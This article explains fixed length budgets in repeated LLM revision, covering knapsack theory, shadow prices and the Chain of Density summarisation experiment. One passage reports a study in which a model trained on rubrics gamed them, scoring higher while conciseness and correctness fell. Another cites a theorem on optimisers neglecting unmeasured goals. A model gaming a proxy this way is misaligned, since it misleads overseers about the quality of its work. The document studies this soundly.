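# Fixed length budgets in repeated text revision by language models

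## Revision loops, length budgets and the problem they address

Language models often write in rounds, in which a person or program asks for a draft, collects criticism, and asks for a new version that addresses it. Texts that go through many rounds tend to get longer. A fixed length budget requires each new version to be no longer than the last, so whoever adds something must also cut something. Engineers apply such budgets to summaries, the instructions that steer a model, and the notes that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) keeps as it works.

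An invented example shows the difference. Here is a paragraph of 60 words:

> The town closed Mill Street to cars for six weeks last spring. Shops on the street reported higher sales during the closure. Traffic on the neighbouring roads rose by about 4 per cent. Most residents who answered a survey liked the change. Later this year, the council will consider whether to make the closure permanent.

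Three readers comment on the paragraph, one per round. The first asks how much sales rose, the second how many people answered the survey, and the third how the shops got their deliveries. With no length limit, the reviser answers each reader by adding a sentence: "The rise was 9 per cent", then "Of 1,400 households, 212 returned the survey", then "Delivery drivers had to unload at the corner and carry goods by hand". The paragraph grows to 66, 73 and finally 86 words, and it still contains every word of the original, including "It is worth noting that".

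Now suppose each version must have exactly 60 words. The sales figure fits once the reviser strikes out "It is worth noting that". The survey figures fit once the first two sentences become one. The deliveries need 13 more words, and by then there is little filler left, so the reviser gives up the sentence about the council, which also has 13:

> When the town closed Mill Street to cars for six weeks last spring, its shops reported that sales rose 9 per cent. Traffic on the neighbouring roads rose about 4 per cent. Of 1,400 households, 212 answered a survey, and most respondents liked the change. Delivery drivers had to unload at the corner and carry goods by hand.

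A haulage firm would probably prefer this version, but it omits the only sentence about whether the street will close permanently, which a resident might want to know. None of the three readers had asked to remove that sentence.

### The loop and the budget

In a revision loop, a model repeatedly produces a new version of a text from the previous one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write the simplest case as $V_{t+1} = R_\theta(V_t)$, where $V_t$ is the text after $t$ rounds and $R_\theta$ is the model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, so only the text changes from round to round. Many loops also give the model a critic's comments or a new document each round, so it has a new reason to add text each time.

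A length budget limits the length of each version in one of three ways. A cap sets a maximum of N, a constant length requires exactly N, and a shrinking length lowers N each round. When the reviser has nothing new to say, a cap allows a shorter text, a constant length can lead to padding, and a shrinking length still requires a cut. Some systems instead use a length penalty, which penalizes each word rather than forbidding it. The two approaches are linked by the shadow price, which is the value that one more word of budget would add.

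A length budget can be set in words, characters, sentences or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The choice of unit affects the text: a sentence limit leaves room for very long sentences, a character limit favours short words and abbreviations, and under a token limit unusual names take up more of the budget because models tend to split them into several tokens. Models also meet targets in some units more easily than in others. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) reports that between 27.5 and 83.6 per cent of first drafts met a word target, depending on the target, compared with 0.7 to 24.7 per cent for token targets. After two rounds of automated revision, 75.3 to 99.8 per cent met word targets and 29.3 to 72.9 per cent met token targets.

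Such failures are the reason to separate a requested budget from an enforced one. A requested budget exists only in the prompt. With an enforced budget, a program counts the length and rejects or cuts any version that breaks the limit. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive*, gave GPT-4o a newspaper article and a summary, stated the summary's word count, and specified a range of lengths that the edited summary had to avoid. GPT-4o followed this instruction in 0.7 to 8.2 per cent of runs, depending on the condition, while human participants given the same task followed it in 70 to 79 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a forbidden range is a more unusual rule than a maximum, so the result doesn't show how well current models keep to a maximum. It does show that a limit in a prompt can't be assumed to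 have worked unless the length is counted.

The way a program enforces the budget also affects what is lost. It can cut an overlong version at the limit, which removes whatever comes last, or reject it and ask the model for a new one, which lets the model choose what to remove.

### Four ways to make room

The length of a text obeys a simple account. If a round adds $a_t$ words and removes $d_t$, then

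$$|V_{t+1}| = |V_t| + a_t - d_t.$$

Accretion is the growth of a text when its revisions add more words than they delete. To keep the length constant, each round $t$ must delete as many words as it adds ($d_t = a_t$). This requirement doesn't restrict which words are deleted, and they can come from four places.

The least harmful way to make room is to cut slack, meaning words that add no content, such as filler, repetition and the phrase "It is worth noting that" in the example. The reviser can also compress the text by saying the same thing in fewer words, as it did when it merged the two opening sentences about Mill Street. Neither method removes content, but both may make the text less comfortable to read.

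A trade removes less valuable content to make room for more valuable content. Whether a revision is a trade depends on the reader or purpose. Replacing the council's decision with the delivery problem is a trade for the haulage firm, but the resident loses the more valuable content.

The remaining possibility is that content drops out unnoticed. For example, the reviser could have shortened "its shops reported that sales rose by 9 per cent" to "sales at its shops rose by 9 per cent". This saves one word but unintentionally turns the shopkeepers' claim into an established fact.

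Losses of this last sort may have nothing to do with the budget. A model asked for a new version often generates the whole text again instead of deleting a phrase from the old one, and it can drop any qualification in the process. Rewriting loss is content that disappears because of this regeneration, whether or not the budget required its removal, and it can happen even when the text is getting longer. To attribute lost details to a limit, researchers therefore need to compare the loop with a second one run on the same texts without a limit.

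In the Mill Street example, the word count is 60 after every round, so it does not show what was added or removed. Counting edits does not help much either. Wu and colleagues track both word count and edit distance, the number of character changes between two versions relative to their length, but acknowledge that neither fully captures whether the meaning has stayed the same. Researchers therefore have to track content too. They can list the facts in the first version and look for each one in later versions, or set content anchors, which are words or phrases that a revision must keep. They can also compute entity density, the number of distinct named entities divided by the number of tokens, which the Chain of Density experiment on summaries was designed to raise at constant length. Even a full inventory of facts shows only what was added and removed, so to call the exchange a trade, someone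 must also judge whether the added or the removed facts were worth more.

### Why revision without a limit adds text

Critics can ask for a missing sales figure more easily than they can object to a superfluous sentence, because objecting requires them to imagine the text without it, which people often fail to do. The best-known evidence comes from a series of experiments that Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz published in *Nature* in 2021. In one experiment, described in Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, the researchers offered 197 passers-by on a university quad a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof that rested on a single block at one corner. The simplest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the wide pillar below. The researchers told all the participants that each added piece would cost 10 cents.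 Of the 98 who were told only this, 40 removed the block, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free.

The extra sentence brought removal to mind but told people nothing new. Adams told UVA Today, the University of Virginia's news site, that when the team quizzed people in both groups, they knew that removal was free. The same interview includes the observation most similar to criticism of a draft. When an organisation's incoming leader asked stakeholders for ideas to improve it, the team counted eight suggestions to add something for every suggestion to remove something.

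Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) note in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* that the tasks in the original work included editing text. The tendency to add rather than subtract is not uniform. A later replication, *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, found no difference between adding and subtracting among adults who had to make a grid symmetrical. In its Lego task, a preference for adding appeared only when the researchers counted solutions that mixed adding and removing as additive.

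Language models also tend to lengthen text when they revise it, in some settings far more strongly than people do. In the summary task of Uhler and colleagues, GPT-4o lengthened the text in 88 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the condition, while humans did so in 42 to 69 per cent of cases. Replacing "change" with "improve" in the instruction raised the human share from 48 to 63 per cent and the model's from 93 to nearly 100. A loop that repeatedly asks for improvement therefore uses the wording that led to longer texts more often.

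*More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with more mixed results. Each model summarised an encyclopedia text on the Roman Empire and then tried to improve its summary, a thousand times. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened its summaries in 98.4 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 59.2 per cent, while Mistral 7B lengthened them in 59.4 per cent. One difference between the two experiments is that these models edited summaries they had just written, whereas Uhler and colleagues supplied a ready-made text. This could affect the results because a wordy first draft leaves more to cut.

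All of these are single edits. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) studied growth over many rounds by running loops of 12 turns with four models. From the second turn on, the model received only its own last output and a one-line instruction. When the instruction was to make a scientific idea more novel and surprising, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a text 4.21 times as long as its first, and Llama-3.1-8B with one more than 16 times as long. In the last turn, fewer than 8.4 per cent of the two- and three-word phrases in Llama's text were new to the conversation, compared with 84.3 per cent in Claude's. A length budget could therefore have removed a great deal of repetition from Llama's text before removing any ideas, but it would have started to remove content from Claude's much sooner.

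Instructions also grow longer when a model rewrites them for itself or another model. *ESPO* (2026) calls this "prompt bloat" and reports that each iteration tends to add rules and caveats. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), prompts kept growing on two of three tasks after performance had largely levelled off.

Automatic critics may strengthen the pull toward longer drafts. Many of them use a rubric, a list of grading criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well on medical and scientific rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria for whether something is present, while conciseness, relevance and factual correctness declined. The experiment concerns training,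 not revision, and the link between these criteria and longer answers is a correlation. But the same incentive could easily arise in revision, because when a critic checks a draft against a list of things it should mention, an extra sentence can satisfy a criterion and seldom makes the draft fail one.

Text can settle at a stable length under repeated revision. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, and all 50 settled within the ten rounds into a state where the text and its length barely changed. With randomness in the model's word choice at its minimum, the average edit distance fell from 0.059 in the first round to 0.0003 in the last. But their prompt asked for conciseness and forbade new information, and no critic took part, so nothing in the loop encouraged the model to add material. A length budget is useful when a critic makes requests,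 new sources keep arriving, or an instruction rewards adding more.

### The budget as a forcing function

Designers use the term "forcing function" for a constraint that blocks the next step until the user has done a required one they might otherwise forget. *4 constraints*, a set of lecture slides from Louisiana State University, describes it as a form of physical constraint in which failure at one stage prevents the next. PSNet's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2016), a patient-safety site's note on the psychologist Donald Norman's 1988 book, credits him with illustrating the idea. For example, a cash machine that returns the card before it pays out prevents customers from taking the money and leaving the card behind.

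With an enforced budget, the model cannot add a sentence until it cuts other text to make room. A requested budget is more like the reminder that removing Lego pieces is free. The reminder helped, but 39 of 99 people still did not remove the block.

Unlike the cash machine, which makes the customer take the card, a length budget makes the reviser remove words without ensuring that the reviser weighs them first. The reviser can meet the limit by cutting padding until none is left, then by tightening the wording, and after that by cutting content, whether chosen carefully or not. The first question is whether the limit leads revisers to weigh new material against what it would replace, or whether the room comes from padding, tighter wording and details lost unnoticed. The second is how much the limit harms readability and nuance, since dense prose can be hard to follow and "about" and "reported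 that" are among the easiest words to cut.

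## What theory predicts when every version must fit a fixed length

Revising under a cap is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable objects. In a text, the objects are items of content such as facts or sentences. Item $i$ takes up $\ell_i$ words and has a value $v_i$ for the reader. If $x_i$ is 1 when the reviser keeps the item and 0 when it does not, the best text under a cap of N words solves

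$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \ell_i x_i \le N.$$

For now, assume that the values of the items simply add up.

### A worked example

Three invented items, A, B and C, fill a cap of 60 words, and a critic proposes a fourth, D:

| Item | Words | Value | Value per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| B | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| C | 20 | 3 | 0.15 |
| D (proposed) | 15 | 4 | 0.267 |

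Without a limit, the reviser adds D and the text grows to 75 words, with a total value of 23. Under the cap, the reviser must remove something to add D. Replacing C raises the total value from 19 to 20, while replacing B lowers it to 17 and replacing A lowers it to 13. The best choice is therefore to replace C, which leaves five words unused.

The capped text is worth 3 less than the 75-word one. In this model a limit can only rule texts out, so it never raises the best achievable value. The case for a cap must depend on something the model omits, such as the reader's time or the tendency of revisers to look for cuts only when they have to.

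Now suppose the first version also contained 15 words of filler and the cap was 75. The reviser can replace the filler with D, which keeps the length at 75 words and raises the value from 19 to 23 without losing any content. D also fits under the original cap if the reviser can compress A, B and C from 60 words to 45. The model predicts a trade only when slack and compression together free fewer than 15 words.

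### The price of a word

The shadow price is the value of one more word of budget, and it gives the reviser a threshold for new material. The University of Waterloo's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, also describes it as the opportunity cost of using one unit of a resource, since a word used for one item is not available for another. If items were divisible, the five unused words in the example would hold a quarter of C, and one more word would add 0.15 in value. The shadow price is therefore 0.15, and D is worth including because its value per word is higher, at 0.267.

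Facts and sentences are harder to divide. If items must stay whole, raising the cap above 60 words adds nothing until it reaches 75, where C fits again and the total rises by 3. Even for divisible resources, *marginal values*, a note from Mexico's national university (UNAM), says that the shadow price is reliable only for small changes. The manual for AIMMS, an optimisation program, describes such values as being of very limited use when items must stay whole.

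The shadow price is therefore a rough guide for a reviser. A five-word detail worth 1 adds 0.2 per word, which is more than C adds, but replacing C with it lowers the total from 19 to 17. If D has already replaced C, the detail fits into the five spare words and raises the total to 21.

### A cap compared with a penalty

With a penalty of λ per word, the reviser maximises total value minus λ times the length. It can then judge each item alone, keeping it if its value per word exceeds λ. Any penalty between 0.15 and 0.267 selects A, B and D, the same items as the 60-word cap. At a penalty of 0.1, the reviser keeps all four items, and the text has 75 words.

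Hugh Everett proved a general link between the two methods in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. A text that scores best under a length penalty is also the most valuable text of its length or shorter. If a more valuable text of the same length or shorter existed, it would have scored higher after the penalty too. Everett called the penalty method "fail-safe" for this reason, but acknowledged that it does not find a solution to every problem.

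The example has such a gap. Under a cap of 35 words, the best text consists of A and D, with a value of 14. No penalty produces this text, because any penalty low enough to keep D also keeps B, which is worth more per word. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, note that for many practical problems no penalty matches the limit exactly, though one may come close enough to be useful.

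The difference matters more in a loop because critics keep proposing additions. Suppose the next critic suggests item E, with 20 words and a value of 8. Under the 60-word cap, the best text is now A, B and E, so the reviser removes D one round after adding it. With a penalty of 0.2, the reviser keeps A, B, D and E, and the text grows to 75 words. A penalty excludes weak material but lets the text grow for as long as critics propose strong material, while under a cap the threshold for inclusion rises as the proposals improve.

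### Choosing sentences under a budget

Values rarely add up as neatly as they do in the example. If B already explains most of what D says, D might add only 1 instead of 4, and trading C for it would lower the total to 17. Lin and Bilmes (2010), in *Multi-document Summarization via Budgeted Maximization of Submodular Functions*, built this overlap into a method for choosing sentences from several documents. A submodular function is one with diminishing returns: a sentence adds at least as much to a small selection as to a larger one that contains it. If $f(S)$ is the value of a selection $S$, then for any sentence $x$ outside a larger selection $T$ that contains $S$,

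$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \ge f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T).$$

Their greedy rule starts with an empty summary and repeatedly picks the sentence that adds the most value for its length, given what is already there. It skips sentences that no longer fit. At the end, it compares the result with the best single sentence and returns whichever is worth more. This comparison guards against a short sentence crowding out a more valuable long one. For example, a two-word sentence worth 2 has more value per word than a 60-word sentence worth 30, but if the limit can't fit both, choosing the short one first leaves no room for the other.

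In the worked example, the greedy rule selects A, B and D, which is the best choice. In general, it guarantees only a fraction of the best achievable value. For years researchers put that fraction at 39.3 per cent, although the original proof had a gap. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) closed the gap and raised the guarantee to 40.5 per cent, for functions whose value never falls when items are added. This is the worst case, and results are often much closer to the best.

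Diminishing returns describe repetition reasonably well, but not facts that depend on each other. In the Mill Street paragraph, "212 returned the survey" is more useful once the reader knows that 1,400 households could have done so. A qualification such as "the shops reported" has no value by itself, but may be essential once the claim it qualifies is included. A reviser that scores each phrase separately could easily keep the claim and cut the qualification.

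### Swapping words at a constant length

Lin and Bilmes select once, from a complete list. Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, describe a procedure closer to a revision loop, because it improves a summary step by step without ever changing its length. The summary consists of words taken from one news sentence, in their original order. To make a summary of $s$ words from a sentence of $n$ words, the program works as follows:

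1. It picks $s$ words from the sentence at random.
2. It swaps one randomly chosen word in the summary for one outside it.
3. It scores the new summary for fluency, using language models that estimate how predictable the wording is, and for similarity in meaning to the full sentence.
4. It keeps the new summary if the score is at least as high as before, and otherwise returns to the old one.
5. It repeats the swaps a set number of times, then starts again from other random selections and returns the best summary found in any run.

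The search needs restarts because a summary can reach a point where no single swap improves it, even though a very different selection of words would score higher. For a sentence of 30 words and a summary of eight, the formula in the paper gives 192 swaps per run and about 67 runs, so the search tries at most 13,000 of the 5.9 million possible selections. Schumann and colleagues checked every possible selection for shorter sentences and found that the program had missed the best score in only 3 per cent of cases for sentences of 25 to 30 words.

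One example shows how a summary can include more information without getting longer. The source sentence is about a German container ship that ran aground at the entrance to the port of Le Havre. With scoring models trained on news articles, the ten-word summary was "a container ship ran aground but there were no casualties". With models trained on headlines, it was "container ship ran aground at french port but no casualties". The second version omits "a", "there" and "were", which makes room for the location without losing other information. Both versions omit "authorities said", so they present an official statement as fact.

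*Recent Trends in Unsupervised Summarization* (2023), a survey, notes that such searches are slow and that keeping the source's word order can make the result less coherent. The method also has two advantages over most revision loops. It rejects any swap that lowers the score, whereas many loops accept whatever the model writes next. It also keeps the full sentence available, so a word dropped at one step can return at a later one.

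### What the reviser has to get right

A length cap should lead to good trades only if the reviser can rank content by value, can measure length, and pursues the real value instead of a proxy for it.

In the worked example, ranking errors can leave the text worse than if the reviser had ignored the critic. A reviser that makes room for D by removing A, B or C at random ends up with an average value of 16.7, compared with 19 if it makes no change. Even a reviser that usually recognises C as the weakest item may lose value on average. A correct trade gains only 1, while a wrong one loses 2 or 6, so a reviser that picks A or B equally often when it is wrong must be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Without a cap, the same reviser would add D and lose nothing. A critic's request may also make ranking harder, since it draws attention to the new item and gives no reason to keep the old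 ones.

A reviser that overestimates the length of its text cuts content that would have fitted. One that underestimates it may submit all four items, 75 words in total. If a program then cuts the text at 60 words, the round achieves nothing when D comes last, and C shrinks to a five-word fragment when D comes first.

A reviser that uses a stand-in for value can score well on it while leaving out important content. Suppose it counts named entities, the quantity behind entity density, and that A contains one, B two, C five and D four. The highest count under 60 words is 11, from B, C and D. Their real value is 13, and the text has lost A, its most important item.

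A real example comes from the summaries of Schumann and colleagues. In the source sentence, Fidel Castro was "cuba's president of the council of state" and had met a Chinese delegation. For an eight-word summary, the program returned "fidel castro 's president met with chinese delegation". This scored well for fluency and similarity but wrongly implies that Castro had a president. The scores were also a weak guide near the top of the range. In the few cases where the exhaustive search found a higher-scoring summary than the program had, that summary matched the human-written headline better only 21 per cent of the time.

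Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a formal reason to expect trouble when an agent with a limited resource optimises an incomplete measure. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that all draw on the same resource, but the agent's measure covers only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the measure ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the measure includes.

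In a text of fixed length, the shared resource is words. If the measure counts facts or names but ignores readability and qualifications, the reviser can score higher by replacing words that make the text readable or qualify its claims with more facts or names. Without a length limit, it could add names and leave the qualifications alone. The theorem applies to quantities that vary smoothly and an optimiser that continues to the end, so it doesn't predict how much a few rounds of revision would destroy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, where the measure includes two of four attributes, the person's total benefit first rises and then falls. A revision loop of this kind could look successful if checked only after the early rounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the measure over time, in response to what the agent has neglected, can avoid the loss.

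Adding the missing attributes to the measure may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, identifies conditions under which optimisation can still end badly even when the agent cares about every attribute that people care about.

### Why many rounds are harder than one selection

A reviser can make the best choice in every round and still finish with a poor text. Suppose the cap is 60 words and the text consists of one 40-word item, X, with a value of 11. A critic proposes Y, which has 30 words and a value of 10. X and Y together exceed the cap, so the reviser rightly keeps X. The next critic proposes Z, which has 30 words and a value of 9. Y and Z together would fill the cap exactly and be worth 19, but Y has already been discarded, so the reviser keeps X and its value of 11.

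Mathematicians call this the online knapsack problem. They measure a strategy by the share of the best possible total that it achieves in the worst case. Fotakis, Gourvès and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Recourse and Size Bounds for Online Knapsack with Removable Items*, study the version in which an item's value equals its size. If the strategy can never remove an item it has accepted, no guarantee is possible, because a tiny early item can block a later one that would have filled the whole knapsack. With removal, the best achievable guarantee is 61.8 per cent. Allowing the strategy to bring back one discarded item raises this to two thirds, and allowing three such retrievals raises it to four fifths. If no item takes up more than five eighths of the knapsack, a guarantee of three quarters is possible with one retrieval.

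Text is harder than this because a sentence's value may have little to do with its length. When value and size are unrelated, being able to remove items no longer guarantees a fixed strategy any share of the best total, but extra storage does. *Online Knapsack Problems with a Resource Buffer* (Han, Kawase and colleagues, 2019) studies strategies that collect items in a larger container and choose the final contents at the end. If the container is at least one and a half times the size of the bag, a strategy can secure half the best total, and the share approaches 100 per cent as the container grows. For a 60-word paragraph, this would mean keeping 90 words of candidate material beside the draft.

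A limit on the number of items is easier to handle than a limit on their total length. *Online Submodular Maximization with Preemption* (Buchbinder, Feldman and Schwartz, 2015) shows that, when returns diminish, a strategy that holds at most $k$ items and may drop earlier ones can always secure a fixed share of the best total. This corresponds to a list with a maximum number of entries of similar length. All these guarantees cover the worst possible sequence, and ordinary critics aren't trying to produce one, so typical losses should be smaller. The advantage of keeping discarded material also applies to ordinary sequences.

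So far, content has disappeared only because the reviser chose to remove it. Rewriting loss adds to this. If each full rewrite keeps a given fact with probability $p$, the chance that the fact survives $k$ rewrites is

$$P(\text{survival}) = p^k.$$

If a fact has probability $p = 0.95$ of surviving each rewrite, it has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 rewrites, and half the facts would be gone after about 14. At $p = 0.99$, the chance of surviving 20 rewrites is 82 per cent, and half the facts would be gone after about 69. A loss rate too small to notice in a single revision can therefore remove most of a text's original details over many revisions.

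The formula assumes that each rewrite is independent of the ones before, that $p$ stays the same, and that a lost fact never returns. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. Some facts are more secure than others. If half of them always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.9, the average loss in the first round is still 5 per cent, but 56 per cent of the facts remain after 20 rounds instead of the 36 per cent the formula gives. The value of $p$ can also fall if the length shrinks each round, or rise towards 1, as it must have done when Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise abstracts and the text almost stopped changing. Experiments on agents that rewrite a memory of limited size measure the loss directly.

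If the reviser can consult the original source and restores each missing fact with probability $q$ in every round, the expected share of facts present settles at $q/(1-p+q)$ instead of falling towards zero. With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, that share is one half.

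## The Chain of Density experiment: denser summaries at constant length

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) used a prompt called Chain of Density to have GPT-4 summarise a news article and then rewrite the summary four times, fitting in more of the article each time without using more words. (The first author is Griffin Adams, not the Gabrielle Adams of the Lego experiments.) OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The experiment is still useful because the published prompt, measurements and examples let readers trace where the room for new material came from.

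### Five summaries from one prompt

GPT-4 received the article and a single set of instructions, and it returned all five summaries in one answer. The instructions told it to carry out two steps five times:

1. Identify one to three informative entities in the article that the previous summary lacks.
2. Write a denser summary of identical length that keeps every entity and detail of the previous one and adds the missing entities.

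An "entity" here is any specific detail of up to five words that is relevant to the main story, new to the summary and present in the article. It can come from anywhere in the article, which works against lead bias, the tendency of summaries to draw mostly on the opening.

The first round has no previous summary to revise, so the prompt describes the first version separately. GPT-4 should write four or five sentences, about 80 words in total, with hardly any specific information, and reach that length with wordy language and fillers such as "this article discusses". Adams and colleagues thus had GPT-4 start with filler that it could later cut to make room for more information.

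The prompt allowed GPT-4 to merge ideas, compress the wording and remove uninformative phrases in later versions of the summary. It did not allow GPT-4 to drop an entity, and if space ran out, GPT-4 had to add fewer new ones. If GPT-4 had followed these rules exactly, it would have stopped adding entities once it had removed the filler and tightened the wording as far as possible. Whenever it dropped an entity, it broke the rules, and the prompt gave no guidance on which one to drop.

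GPT-4 had an advantage over revisers that are given only their last draft. The article and all the earlier versions stayed in its context, so it could restore a detail it had dropped.

### More entities at nearly the same length

Adams and colleagues ran the prompt on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with short human-written summaries. They compared the results with those summaries and with plain GPT-4 summaries, written from a prompt that asked only for a very short summary of no more than 70 words. They used one program to count distinct named entities and another to count tokens, which here are whole words and punctuation marks.

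| Summary | Tokens | Entities | Entity density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 |
| Version 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 |
| Version 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 |
| Version 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 |
| Version 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 |
| Human | 60 | 8.8 | 0.151 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 70 | 8.5 | 0.122 |

The average number of entities almost doubled between the first and fifth versions, which had the same average length. The largest gain came in the first rewrite, which added 2.3 entities and shortened the text by five tokens. The length later rose from 67 tokens in version 3 to 72 in version 5, so adding some of the later entities took extra words.

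A reviser can raise entity density by adding entities or by deleting other words. If version 2 had stayed at 72 tokens, its 8.7 entities would have given a density of 0.121 instead of 0.129. Shortening therefore accounted for about a fifth of the first increase in density.

Like a constant word count, the averages don't show what GPT-4 dropped. The average number of entities rose by 0.9 between versions 3 and 4, which could mean that GPT-4 added 0.9 and dropped none, or added three and dropped 2.1. The prompt asked for at least one new entity per round unless space ran out, so an average gain below one is weak evidence that GPT-4 dropped some. But the count may also have missed some additions, because the prompt's broad definition of an entity includes details such as damage to a car's front wing, which a program that looks for names would not count.

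Adams and colleagues made three further measurements of how GPT-4 rewrote the text. For abstractiveness, they averaged the squared lengths of the runs of words that a summary copies from the article. Squaring gives long runs extra weight, so a run of ten words counts for 100 and a run of five for 25. The score fell with each version, which means that GPT-4 moved further from the article's wording. For fusion, they estimated how many of the article's sentences contribute to each summary sentence, and this number rose. Finally, the average position of those source sentences moved from the opening towards the middle and end of the article.

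The rise in fusion is good evidence of compression because it means GPT-4 combined material from more parts of the article in each sentence. The abstractiveness score is weaker evidence because vague filler also copies little from an article. All five versions, including the padded first one, were more abstractive than the human and plain GPT-4 summaries.

### What the Grand Prix summary lost

The paper's main example is an article about the Chinese Grand Prix, in which Jenson Button's car hit Pastor Maldonado's. The first summary uses 72 words to describe the collision, Button's penalty and Maldonado's retirement. The fifth has 58 words but adds the drivers' teams, the size of the penalty, two penalty points on Button's licence, and what happened to four other drivers.

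Following individual details from one version to the next gives a less flattering picture:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 72 | 57 | 53 | 61 | 58 |
| The two were racing for 13th place | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Damage to the cars | Yes | No | No | Front wing and rear end | "Damage" only |
| Nico Rosberg drove a Mercedes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
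| Fernando Alonso was close to the crash | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The penalty was five seconds | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The crash happened on lap 49 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last rewrite, GPT-4 shortened "front wing damage" and "rear-end damage" to "damage" and added "lap 49", even though it had been prompted to keep every entity and detail. A mechanic would want to know which parts broke, while someone looking for the crash in a recording would want the lap, and the output shows no sign that GPT-4 compared the two. GPT-4 also used space for the adjective "incident-packed" and for a clause about Alonso that it had cut one version earlier.

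The length limit may not have required this loss. Restoring the full account of the damage to version 5 would add ten words and bring it to 68, which is still shorter than the first version. If the first version set the limit, the missing parts look like rewriting loss. But version 4 had only 61 words, so if GPT-4 was matching the length of its latest draft, it did need to cut something.

GPT-4 broke the rules more clearly when it dropped "Mercedes", a named entity on any definition, one version after adding it. Dropping "13th place" does more harm to the meaning. In the last version, Button falls to 14th, and a reader who doesn't know he was racing for 13th could easily imagine a much bigger fall. The reader needs both positions, as with the survey figures in the Mill Street paragraph.

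### Which version was best?

Four of the five authors judged the summaries themselves. For each article, they saw the five versions in random order and picked the best. Adams and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate each version from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

| Version | First-place votes (%) | Informativeness | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 4.34 | 4.96 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 4.62 | 4.92 | 4.58 |
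| 3 | 23.0 | 4.67 | 4.84 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 4.74 | 4.75 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 4.73 | 4.61 | 4.58 |

The paper contains two errors about these votes. The text says version 1 received the largest share from three of the four annotators, but the percentages it gives, 28, 43 and 31.4, are in the table's row for version 2. The table must be right, since version 1 came last overall. The fourth annotator's shares also add up to 116 per cent. They match vote counts that total 100 but were divided by 86. Dividing the same counts by 100 reproduces the overall shares, so this error does not affect the totals.

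Agreement among the annotators was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Adams and colleagues point out that versions 3, 4 and 5 received 61 per cent of the votes, but random picking would have given these three of the five versions 60 per cent. The average version number chosen was 3.06, against 3 for random picking. The votes do show that the annotators disliked the padded first version and chose the densest one less often than chance would predict.

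Adams and colleagues infer from the median vote, which fell on version 3, that people prefer a density of about 0.15, close to that of human summaries and above that of plain GPT-4 summaries. The most popular version had a lower density of 0.129, barely above the 0.122 of the plain summaries. The claim that people prefer denser summaries than GPT-4 writes by default is based on a comparison of averages, because no annotator compared a Chain of Density summary with a plain or human one.

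GPT-4's ratings show more clearly how the benefits and drawbacks of density change from one rewrite to the next. Informativeness rose by 0.28 in the first rewrite, over two thirds of its total rise, and had stopped rising by the last. Coherence fell by more each time, by 0.04, 0.08, 0.09 and then 0.14. This is the pattern to expect when a reviser uses up the harmless cuts early. The differences are small, though, and GPT-4 was judging its own work. Its overall ratings correlated with the annotators' votes at only 0.31.

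GPT-4 also rated whether the article supported everything in each summary, and the average ratings stayed between 4.96 and 5. These ratings suggest that the summaries contained few invented facts, but they don't measure lost facts, because a summary that drops "13th place" can still be fully supported by the article.

The paper gives two examples in which the annotators compared versions 2 and 3. In the first, about the football pundit Gary Neville criticising a referee for not awarding Newcastle a penalty, the annotators preferred the denser version. That version names the opponents, Liverpool, and two of their goalscorers, and makes room by shortening "a potential route back into the game" to "a comeback". This compression is sensible, but the rewrite also changes "criticized" to "slammed" and no longer describes the tackle on the Newcastle player as reckless.

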